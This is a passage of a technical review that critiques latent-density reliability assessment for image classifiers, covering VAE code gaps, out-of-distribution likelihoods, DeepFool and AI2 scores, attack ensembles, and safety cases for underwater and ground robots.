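$$\eta^{T} J^{T} J\,\eta$$

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric. Khan and Storkey add a similar term for the spread of the code distribution that a VAE outputs. The metric differs from image to image and can be much larger in some directions than in others. On MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces), a step in the most sensitive direction barely altered the image but greatly changed its reconstruction.

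They also trained 50 VAEs on each of the first two datasets, multiplying the KL penalty by factors from 0.01 to 10. Larger penalties made the encoder less sensitive but also made the reconstructions blurrier. The size of a ball's latent region therefore depends partly on a training setting unrelated to the operational profile.

If the encoder is 33% more sensitive in all 8 latent directions at one image than at another, the first image's ball covers about ten times the latent volume. If the two images have equal densities, the method gives both balls the same weight, although the first covers about ten times as much probability. The method also uses one density for the whole ball, even though a small change in pixels can move the code from a dense region to an empty one.

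### Gaps between the codes

VAE training pulls the code distribution of each image towards the prior, but the codes of all images together can still form clusters with empty regions between them. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, measured this with entropy, which is higher when codes are spread more evenly. They first rescaled the codes to match the mean and covariance of the standard normal prior, so any remaining shortfall in entropy relative to the prior reflects features such as clusters and holes.

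| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Entropy of VAE codes | Entropy of standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 4.71 | 8.00 |
| CelebA | 64 | 28.88 | 32.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 29.56 | 64.00 |

Taken at face value, the MNIST shortfall of 3.29 means the codes effectively fill about 1/27 of the volume that a standard normal would (e^3.29 is about 27). Also, 4 of the 16 MNIST latent dimensions had collapsed, meaning they carried essentially no information about the image.

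The prior is therefore a poor substitute for the operational profile. Both main papers instead fit a kernel density estimate to the actual codes, but the estimate smooths over many of the gaps. For samples from a standard normal in 10 dimensions, Saha and colleagues calculated that the best bandwidth fell from 0.74 to 0.60 as the number of samples grew. With a bandwidth of 0.60, the estimated density at the centre is about a fifth of the true value, and a hole much narrower than the kernels would disappear.

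Gaps matter less when the tester looks up the density only at the codes of real images, as Dong and colleagues do. They matter more when the tests include latent cells that contain no data, as in the first version of the method, or when someone generates new images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) warn that codes from such gaps can decode into poor or even invalid images.

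### Foreign images with high likelihood

A density model might still be useful if it assigned low densities to images unlike those encountered in operation. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that can calculate the exact density it assigns to an image. The paper reports the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

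| Glow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN. The difference is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits in total, so a typical house number gets a density about 2^3,300 times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 test image. VAEs and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, showed the same pattern. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

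A flow calculates an image's density by multiplying the density of its code by a volume factor. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the code density alone was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but that the volume factor reversed the order. Using only the density of the code, as the main papers' method does, may not prevent this reversal, because SVHN also came out ahead in a version of Glow whose volume factor was the same for every image, so that only the code density could affect the ranking.

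Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would produce such results, although some researchers blame them on imperfect models. Their reason is that a region of high density can still contain very little of the probability. In an 8-dimensional standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the origin, but only about 0.2% of codes lie within one unit of it. An image encoded exactly at the origin would get 16 times the average weight, although images like it hardly ever occur.

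In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) found that out-of-distribution images mostly land in holes in a VAE's latent space and that adversarial examples tend to do the same, and used this to build scores that distinguish both from ordinary images. The position of a code can therefore help detect inputs that don't belong, but the weighting method has the harder task of measuring how common one ordinary image is relative to another.

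### Densities fitted after training

Later work on autoencoders often treats the density of codes as a separate problem to solve after training. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the codes of trained models and used it to generate new images. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Each cell below shows the FID with a single Gaussian, then with the mixture.

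| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 19.21 → 17.66 | 106.37 → 103.78 | 48.12 → 45.52 |
| VAE with a fixed code spread | 33.79 → 17.87 | 94.75 → 86.64 | 48.87 → 49.30 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | 20.42 → 9.39 | 117.44 → 93.53 | 53.67 → 42.73 |

The Wasserstein autoencoder, which pulls the codes as a group towards the prior, improved most on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Ghosh and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the fixed-spread VAE got slightly worse on CelebA. The standard VAE's score on CIFAR-10, 103.78, was still far above the 57.94 for reconstructions of real test images. A tester who draws from a fitted density could therefore test the classifier on images much less realistic than those in the dataset.

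Duarte and colleagues also say that a Gaussian describes an autoencoder's codes poorly. They discuss newer models, including M-flows and the probabilistic autoencoder, that fit a normalizing flow to the codes instead. A flow can represent more complicated shapes than ten Gaussians, and it provides both a density and an easy way to draw new codes.

Replacing the kernel density estimate with a flow could therefore help a tester who generates images and takes a plain mean. It would not help a tester who applies density weights to images collected in operation, because weighting by a more accurate Op(z) would still count their frequency twice.

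## The same classifiers scored by DeepFool and by formal verification

Besides estimating the probability of failure within a ball, Dong and colleagues scored their MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with DeepFool and AI2 in an appendix. DeepFool is an attack that searches for a small change to an image that alters the classifier's answer. AI2 is a verifier that tries to prove that no such change exists within a given radius.

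### How DeepFool finds a small change

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start with a linear classifier that has two labels. It computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the label by the sign of f(x). The boundary between the labels is flat, so the shortest way across is a straight line perpendicular to it:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \text{length of } r = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

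For an image of two pixels with f(x) = 2 and w = (3, 4), the length of w is 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. If distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel, the distance is 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29, because both pixels can then change by the same amount.

A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. For every other label, compute how far its score is behind the current label's score, and how fast the gap changes with each pixel.
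2. Treat each boundary as flat and pick the one that seems nearest.
3. Move the image to that boundary.
4. Repeat from the new position until the label changes.
5. Enlarge the total change by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually took fewer than three rounds. The method is greedy, so the change it finds may not be the smallest. A DeepFool distance is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

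DeepFool also measures the distance to a change in the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture would get an infinite score.

### How AI2 checks a whole set at once

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) uses abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about ordinary programs without running them on every input. AI2 encloses all the images of a perturbation set in a geometric shape. For each layer of the network, it then calculates a new shape that contains every output the layer could produce from the previous shape. If every point in the final shape gives the same label, the network is robust on the whole set.

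The shapes usually contain some extra points. In an example from the paper, the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and one output is 2x₁ − x₂. The goal is to prove that this output never falls below −2. The true outputs are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the claim is correct. But the smallest box around the four points also contains (0, 3), which gives −3, so the proof fails. The proof would succeed with a polygon drawn tightly around the points, but such shapes require too much computation in large networks. AI2 therefore uses zonotopes, a restricted kind of polyhedron that requires less computation.

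"Verified" is therefore a proof, while "not verified" can mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the shapes were too loose.

### One seed per classifier

Dong and colleagues ran AI2 in a tool called ERAN. They chose one seed for each of the four networks and scored it in all three ways.

| Network | Radius of ball | Failure probability in ball | DeepFool distance | AI2 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
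| MNIST, normal | 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | Not verified |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | Not verified |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | Not verified |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | Not verified |

DeepFool and AI2 both address worst-case robustness, while the failure probability measures probabilistic robustness.

AI2's answers are unsurprising at these radii. For the two normally trained networks, "not verified" is probably the only correct answer, because multilevel splitting has normally found actual misclassified points when its estimate is positive. Such large radii also make proofs very hard. In one of their examples, Gehr and colleagues let 84 pixels of a handwritten 8 brighten by at most 0.085 each, while the MNIST balls here let all 784 pixels change by up to 0.3. Webb and colleagues tried a different verifier on a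 small MNIST network, and it ran out of graphics memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3.

The failure probabilities of the adversarially trained networks may be a preset limit of the estimator rather than measurements. Both match e⁻⁵⁰, which is 1.929 × 10⁻²² and gives 1.93 when rounded to two decimals and 1.92 when truncated. Two networks of very different sizes, trained on different datasets, are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. Multilevel splitting stops at a preset minimum probability, which Webb and colleagues set to e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment. If Dong and colleagues set it to e⁻⁵⁰, these two rows show only that the estimator stopped before finding a failure.

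### Averages over the dataset

Dong and colleagues also compared pmi with the average DeepFool distance. They left out AI2 because verifying every ball would take too long.

| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi | Balls drawn for pmi | Average DeepFool distance | Images for DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.000474 | 70,000 | 0.1979 | 70,000 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.000177 | 70,000 | 0.5141 | 70,000 |
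| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 0.3152 | 25,000 | 0.0318 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 0.0968 | 25,000 | 0.3368 | 60,000 |

The adversarially trained network does better on both scores for each dataset. On MNIST, the average distance grew by a factor of 2.6 and pmi fell by a factor of 2.7. On CIFAR-10, the factors were 10.6 and 3.3. Two pairs of networks are weak evidence that the scores usually agree, especially since one network in each pair was trained to resist small changes.

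The unequal sample sizes for CIFAR-10 probably matter little, since sampling error in pmi is already small at 25,000 draws. A more important difference is that pmi is a density-weighted average based on true labels, while the DeepFool average is unweighted and ignores them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies nearly twice as many test images as the normal one, and the DeepFool average counts the difficulty of changing those wrong predictions as robustness.

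For the normally trained MNIST network, pmi is about one-fiftieth of the test error even though ACU is higher than the test error, probably because the density weights count frequency twice. This network's seed in the first table is also far from typical, with a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, while the unweighted average over all the balls is above 0.02.

### The distances have no stated unit

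Dong and colleagues say that DeepFool's distances exceed r, half the smallest distance between classes, in the three rows where adversarial examples are rare. This is wrong for the normally trained MNIST network, where DeepFool's distance is 0.3151 and r is 0.369. The comparison may also mix two kinds of distance, because r is measured by the largest difference in any one pixel and the appendix doesn't specify how DeepFool's distances were calculated.

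By default, DeepFool's score is the Euclidean length of the change divided by the Euclidean length of the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published average scores for two networks per dataset, both in this form and with the largest pixel value in place of Euclidean length.

| Dataset | Euclidean, relative to image | Largest pixel change, relative to brightest pixel | Normal networks of Dong and colleagues |
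|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 and 0.20 | 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.023 and 0.030 | 0.008 and 0.015 | 0.032 |

The figures for the normally trained networks fit the Euclidean scale better. If the distances are Euclidean, a DeepFool distance of 0.3151 can't be compared directly with a ball of radius 0.3.

On the same scale, the 0.3368 for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network looks too large. In PRBench, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassified more than half of its CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. For a mid-grey image, the length of such a change is at most 6% of the image's length. An average of 34% suggests that DeepFool missed much closer adversarial examples, or that the scores are on a different scale. Either way, it is safer to use the average distance to rank networks than to measure how much change they can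 withstand.

### A nearby attack and a tiny failure probability

Adversarial distance and failure probability can rank images differently even when both are accurate. Suppose one image has an adversarial example at distance 0.02, but only one point in 10¹⁵ of the ball around it fools the classifier. Another image has no adversarial example closer than 0.08, but a twentieth of its ball fools the classifier. The second image is more robust by distance but less robust by failure probability. If the ball's radius were 0.05, the second image's failure probability would be zero, and it would be more robust by both scores.

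A classifier can have a very low failure probability and still be easy to attack. Suppose a linear classifier gives all 784 pixels equal weight, and an attacker can fool it by moving every pixel 0.054 in the same direction. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.3 mostly cancels out across the pixels, so it fools this classifier with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, close to the figure for the normally trained MNIST seed. The distance of 0.054 is realistic, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average largest-pixel distance of 0.04 for a fully connected MNIST network.

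### Ensembles of attacks

DeepFool dates from 2015, and researchers now usually run several attacks and keep the best result. AutoAttack, for example, runs four attacks in sequence. The public benchmark RobustBench uses it to rank networks by robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack at one fixed radius.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to the fixed radius because one network can do better at a small radius and another at a large one. They also point out that a high score may reflect a strong network or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack can't distinguish the two.

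Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like DeepFool, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. For each image, they keep the shortest distance d(x) that any attack found. The share of images with d(x) above ε, plotted against ε, shows how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. They build their ensembles greedily, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack lowers the curve most per query (one forward or backward pass through the network).

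They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network. The reference was the best curve from the whole pool of attacks. The table gives the number of test networks on which an ensemble came at least as close to this reference as AutoAttack did.

| Distance measure | 4,000 queries per image | 12,000 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of pixel changes | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
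| Euclidean | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Largest pixel change | not stated | 10 of 13 |

The gains were small for the largest pixel change. On a scale where the reference scores 100%, AutoAttack averaged about 99.2% on the 13 networks and the largest ensemble averaged about 99.6%. The comparison also somewhat favours the ensembles, because the reference came from the same pool of attacks and because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from about ten radii per network.

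The choice of radius had a larger effect on rankings. Varying it moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places under Euclidean distance, and all ten ImageNet networks by at least two under the largest pixel change. An assessor who relies on pmi has the same problem.

An ensemble of this kind would have given Dong and colleagues a much stronger comparison. It could also show whether the two balls with failure probabilities near e⁻⁵⁰ contain adversarial examples that random sampling missed.

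### Newer verifiers

Verifiers have also improved since AI2. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which verified 97% of cases at a radius of 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden units, taking 133 seconds on average. At that speed, 70,000 images would take about 108 days. But Dong and colleagues' MNIST classifier has only 256 hidden units, so computing time is a much better reason to skip verifying the CIFAR-10 network than the MNIST one.

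Many current verifiers bound each unit's output between two linear functions. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites auto_LiRPA, a library for computing such bounds. Some verifiers also use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. A common hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. When a unit's input could be either, the verifier considers the two cases separately, which gives tighter bounds for each. With enough time, this process either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example, but each split can double the number of cases. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024.

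Dong and colleagues suggest using such proofs in their own method. If a verifier can prove robustness only in a smaller region within a ball, they would set the failure probability to the share of the ball that this region covers. This must be a slip, since the cautious value is one minus that share.

Even with this correction, the idea fails for images, because a proof is useful only if it covers essentially the whole ball. A proved radius of 0.1 inside an MNIST ball of radius 0.3 covers (1/3)⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 10⁻³⁷⁴, so the cautious failure probability is practically 1. A proved radius of 0.29 would cover only about three parts in a trillion.

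### Attackers and chance

An attacker doesn't draw images from the operational profile. If most ordinary images have an adversarial example nearby, an attacker who can alter the input can cause an error almost at will, however small pmi is. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in PRBench withstood nearly all mild noise, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Density weights make this worse because they give the least weight to unusual images, which an attacker is free to choose. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary, and that their estimator may miss counterexamples that occupy too little of the ball.

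Worst-case proofs also have an advantage when nobody is attacking. A proof for a whole ball holds for every disturbance inside it, including changes in brightness and blur that uniform noise almost never produces, so the assessor doesn't need to know how often each disturbance occurs.

The main reply is that worst-case scores are not what an operator needs when a system faces only chance disturbances. Dong and colleagues argue that an average minimal distance has limited practical value. They point out that a network is perfectly robust in the worst case only if it withstands every possible perturbation of every input, which is very rarely achievable. An engineer can compare an error rate of one in 10,000 images with a safety target or use it to calculate how often a robot will hit something. There is no general way to convert a DeepFool distance of 0.2 into such a rate. *A Survey of Neural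 Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to accidental corruption, and describes separate methods for each.

This reply seems right for an underwater robot in murky water, provided that pmi is estimated well. It is much weaker for a system that is occasionally attacked. Suppose that pmi is 0.000474, that one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that attacks succeed 90% of the time. The total error rate is then

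$$0.999 \times 0.000474 + 0.001 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0014$$

Attacks cause about two thirds of the errors, though they make up a thousandth of the inputs. The share of attacked inputs is also hard to estimate in advance, since attackers may try more often once they find an attack works.

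## Underwater and ground robots: image data from operation

Dong and colleagues also applied their method to two robots, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle, whose cameras collect images while they carry out a task. MNIST and CIFAR-10, by contrast, aren't tied to any particular machine, so nobody can say which images a classifier trained on them will be given in use.

### Two robots and their detectors

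The underwater vehicle is a simulated BlueROV2, a small submersible with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and sonar. It has to follow a series of waypoints, recognize and inspect equipment, keep a safe distance from it and park in a docking cage. The simulated tank contains six kinds of object. Dong and colleagues collected the training images in a larger simulated pool, where the objects could be farther apart, so that the vision system wouldn't overfit to the tank.

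The ground vehicle is a Jackal, a wheeled robot that has to recognize five traffic signs.

Both robots use YOLOv3, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and labels each box. The method suits this task less well than labelling whole images, because an image with a pipe and a barrel has no single true label. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues removed every image with more than one label, estimated r from the rest and chose a ball radius of 0.06. They then took weights from 8-number codes and estimated failure probabilities in pixel space, as before.

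The result therefore doesn't cover scenes with several objects, which are probably harder. It also covers only the labels, and Dong and colleagues leave for future work errors in locating an object, detecting it in time and tracking it.

The table shows average precision on test images. This score is 1 if the detector finds every object of a class and raises no false alarms.

| Robot | Object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
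|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| | Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| | Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| | Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| | Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| | Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| | Mean | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Ground | Stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| | Park sign | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| | Cycle sign | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| | Cross sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| | One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |
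| | Mean | 0.988 | 0.801 |

For each robot, one class accounts for about half of the drop in the mean. For the underwater robot, that class is the docking cage, which the robot must recognize to finish its mission.

Dong and colleagues report pmi and ACU for the robots only as curves. For the underwater robot, the two estimates were close, and adversarial training improved both. Dong and colleagues again attribute the closeness to a fairly flat profile. The estimates differed for the ground robot, where they warn that adversarial training can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much.

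Their formula, reliability = generalisability × robustness, gives a rough idea of how much precision a detector can lose to adversarial training and still be more reliable. Take mean precision as a stand-in for generalisability, and suppose that the adversarially trained detector withstands all noise. It is then more reliable than the normal detector if the normal detector's robustness is below 0.854/0.917, or 93%, underwater, and below 0.801/0.988, or 81%, on the ground robot. With mild noise, the normal detector could easily be the better choice.

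### How much the codes can hold

The underwater VAE had a reconstruction loss of 0.0026 on training images and 0.0030 on test images, with a KL divergence of 1.73 on both. The small gap suggests that this VAE did not overfit much. The ground robot's VAE had a reconstruction loss of 0.0113 and a KL divergence of 4.78 on training images.

The KL figure is more worrying. The average KL divergence is an upper limit on how much information a randomly drawn code carries about its image. If 1.73 is the total per image in natural-logarithm units, the code can distinguish only about e^1.73, or six, equally common kinds of image. That is roughly enough to tell the six objects apart, but not to also record distance, viewing angle or lighting. By the same calculation, the ground robot's code could distinguish about 120 kinds. The mean code preserves finer differences than a random one, but the decoder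 has learned to treat most of them as noise.

### From pmi to a safety case

Dong and colleagues intend pmi for use in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. The UK requires safety cases for nuclear energy, for example. The argument starts with the whole system and works down to its parts:

1. Experts go through the system with a list of guide words and ask what could go wrong. If the detector sends a "wrong value" to the path planner, the cause may be a misclassification and the consequence a collision.
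2. They trace the chain of events from each cause to its consequence.
3. They combine the chains into a fault tree. An AND gate means that several things must fail together, and an OR gate means that one failure is enough.
4. They look for failure probabilities for the parts that keep the risk to the whole system within its limit.
5. The probability allowed for misclassification becomes the limit for pmi, and the assessor must show with a stated confidence that pmi is below it.

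Suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters with an object, and other faults account for 0.00002 of that 0.0001. A misclassification leads to a loss of safe distance only if the sonar also fails to raise the alarm, which happens 1% of the time. The limit for pmi is then 0.00008/0.01 = 0.008. But if the sonar fails in 10% of the encounters where the classifier errs, perhaps because clutter interferes with both, the limit falls to 0.0008.

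This calculation needs one input per encounter, so Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view. This also makes it more plausible that successive inputs are independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so counting them all would add little evidence.

Dong and colleagues suggest basing the limit for the whole system on the performance of human divers or of people operating vehicles by remote control. They note that data on this may be lacking and urge the industry to collect it.

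An assessor should compare the upper bound with the limit, because a favourable estimate may be due to luck. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a made-up example with a limit of 2.5%, an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The upper bound exceeds the limit, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance, although the true rate may well be below the limit.

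This rule protects only against errors the bound includes. In the earlier example of tidy and untidy digits, the density-weighted upper bound of 1.87% would pass a limit of 2.5%, even though the true pmi was more than twice that limit.

### When the images do not match operation

Even an unweighted mean estimates pmi only if the collected images follow the operational profile. The table below shows how much the mix of signs can matter by recalculating the ground robot's mean precision for different mixes, again as a rough stand-in for accuracy.

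| Mix of signs | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| 60% one-way, 10% of each other sign | 0.989 | 0.661 |
| 60% cross, 10% of each other sign | 0.989 | 0.893 |

The normal detector does about equally well on every sign, so the mix of signs hardly affects its results. But a balanced test set could be seriously misleading for the adversarially trained detector.

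Besides reweighting or simulation, Dong and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or records from similar products to correct the mix. They note that images used only to estimate the profile need no labels. If conditions change during operation, a program could update the density from the live camera feed and use a change detector to catch sudden shifts. This seems useful as an alarm, but measuring how often the classifier fails in the new conditions still requires labelled tests. Zhao adds that weighting can't replace observations of conditions missing from the data, which for the underwater vehicle would include every scene with two objects.

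Simulation makes the assumption harder to defend. The underwater simulator adds random noise so that repeated missions produce different images, but its designers chose the noise, the objects and the route, so the frequencies in the data partly reflect their choices. Dong and colleagues accept simulation only if its realism can be justified, it covers enough scenarios and some real-world testing supports it. They planned further tests in a physical tank with waves and changing light.

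Their check of the cancer-care model CORONET against plain sampling supports the calculation for a given distribution of inputs, but it can't show that the distribution matches future patients.

### What operational records leave out

Real operational data can also mislead if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes. It can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative). Some logs record only that a failure occurred.

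They use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method finds the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with those beliefs and the data. Despite this conservatism, the method is not safe with a crude log.

In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. Restoring 95% confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the assessor doesn't consider the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if the assessor does. The second figure applies only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Without a justified minimum, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

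This is because a sceptic can believe that a good monitor almost never makes this kind of mistake, so that even one would be strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An analysis that combines the two kinds of mistake can't represent this belief, so its "worst case" is too mild. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest value.

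The numbers depend on extremely demanding targets and a deliberately sceptical assessor, so they don't apply directly to the robots. The pmi also combines different mistakes into one figure, though confusing a gas tank with a barrel may matter much less than confusing a pipe with the docking cage. A robot's log should at least record both the classifier's label and the correct one.

Salako and Muhammad also find that if the assessor isn't sure that successive decisions are independent, confidence first rises as successes accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure can mean that the vehicle has stayed in easy conditions. Their main results assume a stable profile within one narrow set of conditions, such as dry daytime city driving at a certain speed with one version of the software. A change in the conditions or the software requires a new assessment or a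 model of the change.

### Profiles stated as categories

Some later reliability work divides the inputs into categories instead of using a latent density. It states how often each category occurs and carries the uncertainty in those frequencies through to the result. Much of this work concerns language models.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and subdomains. Each gets a weight, either a fixed number or a probability distribution. The method also allows a range of prior beliefs about the failure rates, so it produces a band of possible reliabilities instead of a single curve.

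Their test scores show the same effect as the traffic signs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on a harder one. Its weighted average is 87% if the harder test makes up 10% of the work, and 59% if it makes up 90%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the average changes only from 89% to 85%. These figures are best treated as an illustration, because another of their plots ranks GPT-4o second of four models on the harder test, which doesn't fit a score of 55.2%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set their default weights by the sizes of the test sets and say that this is only a stand-in for real use.

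*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the shares from a usage log with an imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids committing to one prior belief about them. If m of M logged inputs fall in a category and the prior has a total weight of s, the standard version of this model puts the category's expected share between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

Suppose 5 of a robot's 50 logged encounters took place in murky water, and s = 2. The expected share of murky water is then between 9.6% and 13.5%. If the classifier errs on 1% of clear images and 10% of murky ones, pmi is between 1.9% and 2.2%. A category missing from the log has an expected share between 0 and 3.8%, so the assessor can't ignore it.

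This range covers only the choice of prior. Five cases in 50 are also compatible with a long-run share from about 3% to 22%, which would put pmi between 1.3% and 3.0%. A cautious bound should include the uncertainty in both that share and the two error rates.

Categories have three advantages over a latent density. An engineer can check them against a log, they don't depend on an encoder's coordinates, and multiplying each category's failure rate by its share counts frequency only once. But they are coarse, and even six objects, three levels of water clarity and four distances make 72 categories, each of which needs enough tests to estimate its failure rate.

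Zhao, a co-author of both main papers on the latent-density method, now recommends using ranges of plausible profiles when exact frequencies are hard to justify. Zhao would use probabilistic robustness only for variation within each category that the profile and the test data don't already include. Real camera images already contain some noise, so surrounding each one with a ball of extra noise can count part of that noise twice.

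## Using latent density to choose which images to test

Engineers need examples of a classifier's failures to improve it, and latent density can help them decide where to look. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) outlined this use in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They argued that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that hardly ever occur in operation, and cited a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear.

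Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) turned the outline into a working method, HDA, in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*. HDA picks common-looking images around which the classifier seems weak, then searches near each one for a hard-to-see change that fools the classifier.

### A global part and a local part

HDA splits the distribution of images in two. The global part describes how often each combination of features occurs, and the local part describes the pixels of images that share those features. If η_z is the set of images that the encoder maps to the code z, then

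$$p(x) = \int p_{\text{local}}(x \mid x\in\eta_z)\; p_{\text{global}}(x\in\eta_z)\,dz$$

For an image of a handwritten 7, the global factor might be how common thick, slanted 7s are, and the local factor might be how common the image's exact pattern of pixels is among those 7s.

In practice, HDA departs from the formula in two ways. It replaces η_z with a small ball around one image, although images with the same code can be far apart in pixel space. It also has no model of how disturbances occur, so it uses image quality instead and treats less visible changes as more probable. That assumption is often wrong, since mud on a lens, for example, is both easy to see and common.

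### Bandwidths from the encoder

The global part comes from a VAE. Huang and colleagues average the Gaussian bumps that its encoder gives the training images, with means μᵢ and spreads σᵢ:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_i,\,\sigma_i^2)$$

This is a kernel density estimate in which the encoder supplies a separate bandwidth for each image, so the tester doesn't have to choose one.

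However, VAE training sets σᵢ by balancing reconstruction against the KL penalty, which has little to do with how much a density estimate should smooth. Chen's formula also narrows the bandwidth as data accumulate, which the VAE's objective does not do directly. For 60,000 images in 8 dimensions, that formula gave a bandwidth of 0.40, leaving out constants. If the encoder's spreads were 0.1, each bump's volume would be about 65,000 (4⁸) times smaller. A test image would then score highly mainly because its code nearly matched that of a training image.

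To check the density, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 codes from it, decoded them and compared the results with the training images. They also grouped the codes into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | FID, codes from the density | FID, uniformly random codes | Match of clusters to classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
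| MNIST | 8 | 0.395 | 13.7 | 0.565 |
| FashionMNIST | 4 | 0.936 | 90.2 | 0.594 |
| SVHN | 4 | 0.961 | 141.1 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.285 | 12.1 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | 32 | 0.231 | 8.9 | 0.166 |

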